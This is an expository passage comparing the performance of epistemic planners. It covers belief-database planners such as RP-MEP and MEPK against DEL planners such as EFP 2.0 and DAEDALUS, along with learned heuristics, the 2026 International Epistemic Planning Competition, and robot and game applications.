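On the few problems tried on both kinds of planner, belief databases were usually faster when plans were long and beliefs were shallow, while planners based on event models handled deeply nested beliefs better. Direct comparisons are rare because the planners use different input languages, and each family can represent problems that the other can't. Most experiments therefore compare planners within one family, and none of those described here compares RP-MEP with the newest DEL planners.

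### The test problems

Four problems about sharing information come up repeatedly.

| Problem | What the agents can do | Typical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Walk along a row of rooms and say things aloud, which people in the same and neighbouring rooms hear | Some agents believe the truth about a secret and others believe something false |
| Gossip | Telephone one another and exchange secrets | Everyone knows every secret |
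| Grapevine | Move between rooms and tell a secret to everyone in the room | Particular agents learn particular secrets, or are wrong about who knows them |
| Selective Communication | Search rooms for survivors, report what they find and carry survivors to a medical area | Some or all of the team believe where every survivor is |

Muise and colleagues made Grapevine by combining Corridor and Gossip. All the agents start in the first of three rooms. Every agent sees who moves where, but only the agents in a room hear what someone says there. Speakers may lie, and listeners believe what they hear unless they already have an opinion.

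A Grapevine goal can require an agent to hold a false belief. For example, the goal may be for Anne to learn Bob's secret while Bob still believes that she has not heard it. Anne moves to the second room, Bob tells Carla his secret in the first room, and Carla then joins Anne and repeats it. Bob sees Carla join Anne but does not hear what she says, so in this model his belief about Anne does not change.

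### How RP-MEP scales

RP-MEP compiles the beliefs into plain facts, then runs a classical planner. Muise and colleagues timed the two stages separately, including on Corridor problems with increasing depth limits.

| Agents | Depth limit | Facts | Compiling (s) | Searching (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 54 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 1 | 70 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 558 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 3 | 5,950 | 15.65 | 0.68 |
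| 3 | 5 | 18,702 | 55.69 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 222,262 | 1,776.10 | Out of memory |
| 7 | 5 | – | Out of memory | – |

Every plan the planner found had eight steps, so the growth comes from the encoding rather than from longer plans. With five agents and a depth limit of 5, a single atom needs 2 × (1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵) = 222,222 facts. The other 40 facts are the same in every row. Almost all the memory therefore stores possible beliefs about one secret, most of which an eight-step plan never uses. Muise and colleagues say that most of the interesting uses they have found need only depth 1 or 2.

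Planning can be slow even at depth 2 when there are many agents and secrets. In Grapevine with eight agents, the total time was 6 to 7 seconds at depth 1 and between 9 and 10 minutes at depth 2. At depth 2, compiling took a little over 4 minutes and the classical planner took the rest.

RP-MEP can use whichever classical planner is best, so it can get faster without changing how it treats beliefs. Muise and colleagues ran the same translations through an older and a newer version of their classical planner. On one Grapevine problem with four agents, the newer version cut the search time from 216 seconds to 2.35 seconds, but its plan had 27 steps instead of 22.

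The Selective Communication problems need longer plans. The table gives results for the largest problem in each of the five scenarios, with four agents.

| Scenario | Steps in the plan | Searching (s) | Total (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one agent must believe where each survivor is | 20 | 0.09 | 1.87 |
| All agents must believe that all the others believe where the survivors are | 42 | 18.29 | 20.06 |
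| Only a commander must believe where the survivors are, and agents can broadcast | 25 | 0.09 | 1.93 |
| As in the second scenario, but agents speak to one person at a time | 30 | 0.60 | 25.91 |
| As in the first scenario, but unknown obstacles block some routes | 73 | 0.59 | 9.16 |

The classical planner found the 73-step plan in just over half a second. Even with two choices at each step, there would be about 10²² sequences of that length, although many would lead to the same states. To find such a plan quickly, a planner needs something to guide it towards the goal, and classical planners have good heuristics for this.

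### RP-MEP against EFP 2.0

Muise and colleagues also compared RP-MEP with EFP 2.0, which searches breadth-first through DEL states. This test compares the two families directly, but only on Grapevine. EFP 2.0 allows lies only if they do not contradict what the listeners already believe. Grapevine fits this restriction because its agents never change their minds. Corridor and the search-and-rescue problems do not, because false beliefs spread there in ways that EFP 2.0 cannot model.

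Each planner had an hour and 32 GB of memory. All the problems in the table have four agents. The last column gives EFP 2.0's time after facts irrelevant to the goal were removed by hand.

| Depth | Parts of the goal | Steps (RP-MEP) | RP-MEP (s) | EFP 2.0 (s) | EFP 2.0, pruned (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.46 | 39.40 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.47 | 2,698.30 | 100.22 |
| 1 | 8 | 12 | 0.46 | Over an hour | – |
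| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9.28 | 48.43 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 9.26 | 3,413.02 | 14.37 |
| 2 | 8 | 27 | 9.76 | Over an hour | – |

EFP 2.0 and RP-MEP found plans of the same length, except that RP-MEP adds a set-up action at depth 2. EFP 2.0 ran out of memory on the problems with eight agents.

RP-MEP was always faster on the original problems, in one case by a factor of more than 5,000. The two planners slow down for different reasons. Raising the depth from 1 to 2 increased EFP 2.0's time by only about a quarter, because its states already determine the truth of formulas of any depth. Going from a four-step plan to a six-step plan multiplied its time by about 70, or a little over 8 for each extra step. This growth is typical of breadth-first search, where every step multiplies the number of states to examine.

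RP-MEP's time rose about twentyfold when the depth limit went from 1 to 2, because the compilation produced 628 facts instead of 116. At a given depth, plan length hardly affected the time. A 27-step plan took half a second longer than a five-step one.

EFP 2.0 should therefore be faster than RP-MEP when plans are short and beliefs are deep. The pruned problems provide limited evidence for this. On the smallest one at depth 2, EFP 2.0 took 0.91 seconds, about a tenth of RP-MEP's time, but it was slower again when the plan needed two more steps. The comparison also favours EFP 2.0 because RP-MEP still had to solve the full problems. With four agents and a depth limit of 2, removing each secret would have reduced RP-MEP's problem by 146 facts.

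An earlier comparison covered greater depths. When Le and colleagues introduced the first version of EFP in 2018, they tested it against RP-MEP on problems about knowledge. According to Muise and colleagues, RP-MEP generally did better at shallow depths and EFP did better as the depth increased. That version of RP-MEP did not yet support always-known facts, so it had to store beliefs about things like the layout of the rooms, and the number of these beliefs also grows with depth. With always-known facts, RP-MEP would probably fall behind at a greater depth than it did in this test.

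### Why the test against MEPK was unfair

MEPK is also a database planner, but it stores arbitrary belief formulas, including ones with "or". When Muise and colleagues tested MEPK on the smallest Grapevine problem, it ran out of memory within seconds, with or without its heuristics. RP-MEP solved the problem in less than a second in total, including the 0.06 seconds its classical planner took to find the four-step plan.

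Muise and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair. MEPK can't make some of RP-MEP's inferences, such as who notices an action, and RP-MEP mixes these with others that MEPK can make on its own. The researchers therefore had to write out the whole chain of consequences for MEPK, so MEPK searched a huge classical encoding with machinery designed for a small set of complex formulas. The opposite test would be just as unfair, because RP-MEP can't represent problems that require reasoning with "or".

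Problems that both planners can express directly give a better idea of their speed. Burigana says in his tutorial that MEPK performed reasonably well in its original experiments, but worse than planners that compile to classical planning, including RP-MEP. Later researchers improved MEPK's search. A 2018 successor, MEPL, beat it on the vast majority of problems tested. Another set of heuristics also made MEPK faster, but that study did not compare them with MEPL. All of these experiments tested planning with formulas or compiled facts, so they give no direct evidence about event models.

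### Faster DEL planners

EFP 2.0 is no longer a good guide to what DEL planners can do. In 2025, Bolander and colleagues reported that their planner DAEDALUS performed better than EFP 2.0 on several standard benchmarks. DAEDALUS starts with a low limit on the depth of reasoning and raises it only if it finds no plan. Burigana's tutorial gives the number of problems on which each planner timed out.

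| DAEDALUS compared with | Domains | Timeouts (other planner) | Timeouts (DAEDALUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFP 2.0 | 6 | 125 | 31 |
| Breadth-first search with full bisimulation contractions | 9 | 104 | 44 |
| DAEDALUS without some optimisations | 9 | 52 | 44 |
| DAEDALUS without canonical contractions | 9 | 170 | 44 |

The comparison with EFP 2.0 includes the Gossip and Grapevine domains. Burigana does not give the total number of problems, so readers cannot convert these counts into success rates.

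The last row is perhaps the most informative. Without canonical contractions, the planner could not detect repeated states with a simple lookup, and it timed out more often than plain breadth-first search. Shrinking the states was therefore not enough by itself. The optimisations in the third row, which include reusing states that no contraction has distorted when the planner restarts with a higher limit, matter less.

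An earlier experiment isolates the effect of smaller states. Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2024), in *Depth-Bounded Epistemic Planning (Preprint)*, tested a version of their algorithm that did not check for repeated states. It was consistently faster than breadth-first search with full contractions, even though the two methods usually generated similar numbers of states. The difference must therefore have come mostly from the cost of handling each state. (The "Selective Communication" problem in this experiment comes from Kominis and Geffner, not from the search-and-rescue scenarios that RP-MEP solved, so the results for the two planners are not comparable.)

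The gap was largest in Switches, a problem in which different colleagues supervise different switches. With eight switches, the depth-bounded planner took 16 seconds and breadth-first search took 5 minutes. With nine, the planner took 3 minutes and breadth-first search took more than 30. Bolander and colleagues designed this problem to show their method at its best, since their planner can reduce every state to a single world. Even so, the planner's slowdown from one extra switch shows that the number of states still grows rapidly when each state is small.

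### Learned heuristics

A good heuristic could reduce the number of states a planner has to search. Briglia and colleagues' planner *deep* uses a neural network to estimate how far each state is from the goal. They trained a separate network for each of six domains and tested it on new problems from the same domain, with a limit of 600 seconds per problem.

| | With the network | Breadth-first search |
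|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 66 | 59 | 61 |
| States expanded | 64 | 242 |
| Time (s) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Steps in the plan | 7 | 6 |

The last three rows cover only the problems that both methods solved, and give interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The network cut the number of states by almost three quarters, but the planner was no faster and solved two fewer problems.

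Part of the reason is that *deep* passes states to the network one at a time. Neural networks run much more efficiently on large batches, and Briglia and colleagues expect batching to bring the time per state close to that of breadth-first search. They therefore use the number of expanded states as their main measure. That is reasonable for judging the network's estimates, but someone who needs a plan today would gain little from the network on average.

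The results also varied between domains. In Collaboration through Communication, the planner expanded 65 states instead of 610 and took 1.0 seconds instead of 1.6. In Grapevine, it solved 8 of 12 problems, while breadth-first search solved 10. Briglia and colleagues suggest that Grapevine is difficult to learn because few action sequences reach the goal, and problems that look alike may need different plans.

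A single network trained on just these two domains was also tested on a wider set of 59 problems, some from domains it had never seen. It solved 55, the same number as breadth-first search. It expanded fewer states (288 against 389) but took about three times as long. So some of what the network learns carries over to other domains, though the saving in states is smaller.

The planner solved 64 of 75 problems with the two-domain network. It solved 62 with the best handwritten heuristic, which uses a planning graph, and 58 with a handwritten heuristic that counts how many parts of the goal are already true.

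*deep* solved 49 of 79 problems when it always expanded the state with the lowest estimate, and 75 when it added the number of steps already taken to the estimate. The estimates are sometimes wrong, and without the step count the planner can follow a misleading one down a very long path. Some of the 79 problems came from the training set, so both totals are probably higher than they would be on new problems.

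Like the tests of DAEDALUS, these experiments compare only DEL planners. Their results also can't be combined with the older ones to rank all the planners. DAEDALUS timed out less often than EFP 2.0, and RP-MEP beat EFP 2.0 on Grapevine, but we can't tell from this whether DAEDALUS or RP-MEP is faster.

### The 2026 competition

The first International Epistemic Planning Competition, held as part of the ICAPS 2026 conference in Dublin, could settle some of these questions. According to its call for planners, teams had to submit their final code by 30 April, and the organisers would run it in May and June. The organisers kept the test problems secret until then, so nobody could tune a planner to them.

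A planner had to read either EPDDL or the simpler JSON files that the plank toolkit produces from it. The organisers scored planners on three criteria, in order of importance.

1. **Correctness:** how many problems the planner solved correctly.
2. **Coverage:** how many problems it could handle.
3. **Efficiency:** how much time and memory it used.

A slow planner with more correct solutions would therefore beat a faster one with fewer. Each solution was a fixed sequence of actions, or "null" if the planner found none, so the contest did not test plans that branch on what an agent observes.

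The rules allowed planners that do not use DEL if they could translate the problems into their own format. But plank checked all the solutions, and EPDDL defines actions using DEL semantics. This could count against a belief database even when its predictions are sensible. In the coin story, Bob wrongly believes the coin shows heads, then looks into the box and sees tails. A database then contains ◇Bob ¬h, meaning that he considers tails possible. Under ordinary product update he has no arrows left, so ◇Bob ¬h is false. If that formula were the goal, RP-MEP would accept showing Bob the coin as a valid plan, but a DEL validator would reject it.

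DEPTH, a DEL planner that uses heuristic search, came second at IEPC 2026. Halim Djerroud developed it at LISV, a French engineering laboratory. LISV's announcement of the award, *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, gives neither the scores nor the winner's name. The result shows that a DEL planner can do well under these rules, but not how it would compare with a belief database. The organisers planned to release all the planners and problems after the contest, which would let other researchers make that comparison.

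### Robots, games and rescue teams

Studies of working systems usually use one approach, so they show what it can do without showing that the other would do worse.

In 2020, Lasse Dissing and Thomas Bolander put a DEL reasoning system on a humanoid robot. Neural networks turned the robot's sensor data into descriptions of actions, which the robot used to update its model of what the people around it believed. It could pass false-belief tests such as the Sally-Anne test, including tests about what one person believes another person believes. This shows that event models can work with real observations, at least in small, controlled scenes where the robot recognises every relevant action.

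Tracking beliefs is easier than planning with them, because the robot only has to update one state at a time. In 2021, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann presented a planner for robots that work with people. Burigana reports that it was faster than the same kind of planner without ordered partition refinement, and faster than the solver that Engesser and colleagues had built for agents who plan separately. Neither comparison measured how well people and robots work together.

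Muise and colleagues used RP-MEP's belief updates in an online version of Hattari, a board game of deduction and bluffing. Each player secretly looks at a numbered card and passes it to the player on the right, who also looks at it. Suppose Anne sees that her card is a 5, passes it to Bob and watches him look. Her database changes as follows.

| Action | What Anne's database contains about the card |
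|---|---|
| Anne looks | Anne holds card 5 |
| Anne passes the card | Bob holds card 5 |
| Bob looks | Bob holds card 5, and Bob believes that he holds card 5 |

Carla sees Anne look but does not see the number, so the first action does not add Anne's card to Carla's database. The same description of "look" works from every player's point of view because one of its effects applies only in the database of the player who is looking.

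The updates took negligible time, but the program did not plan any moves. Here too, the database has no "or", so it cannot record Carla's belief that Anne knows which card she has, whatever its number.

The search-and-rescue problems are closer to a practical use of planning, since a rescue team has good reasons not to share everything: too many messages can overwhelm the people on the team, and a message may reveal the sender's position to an adversary. RP-MEP found plans for all of these problems, usually within seconds. But the tests took place in simulation and measured only planning. Alshehri's earlier work, which supplied the scenarios, also included teams that never communicate and teams that share all new information. Muise and colleagues left out both, so their results do not show whether choosing what to say makes a team more successful.

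Maayan Shvo, Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith studied cases where someone is mistaken about whether a plan will work, perhaps because they don't know that a road on the route has closed. An agent that can reason about this person's beliefs can look for something to say or do that corrects the mistake. Shvo and colleagues used existing epistemic planners to find such actions, and in their user study the approach resolved misconceptions that participants held.
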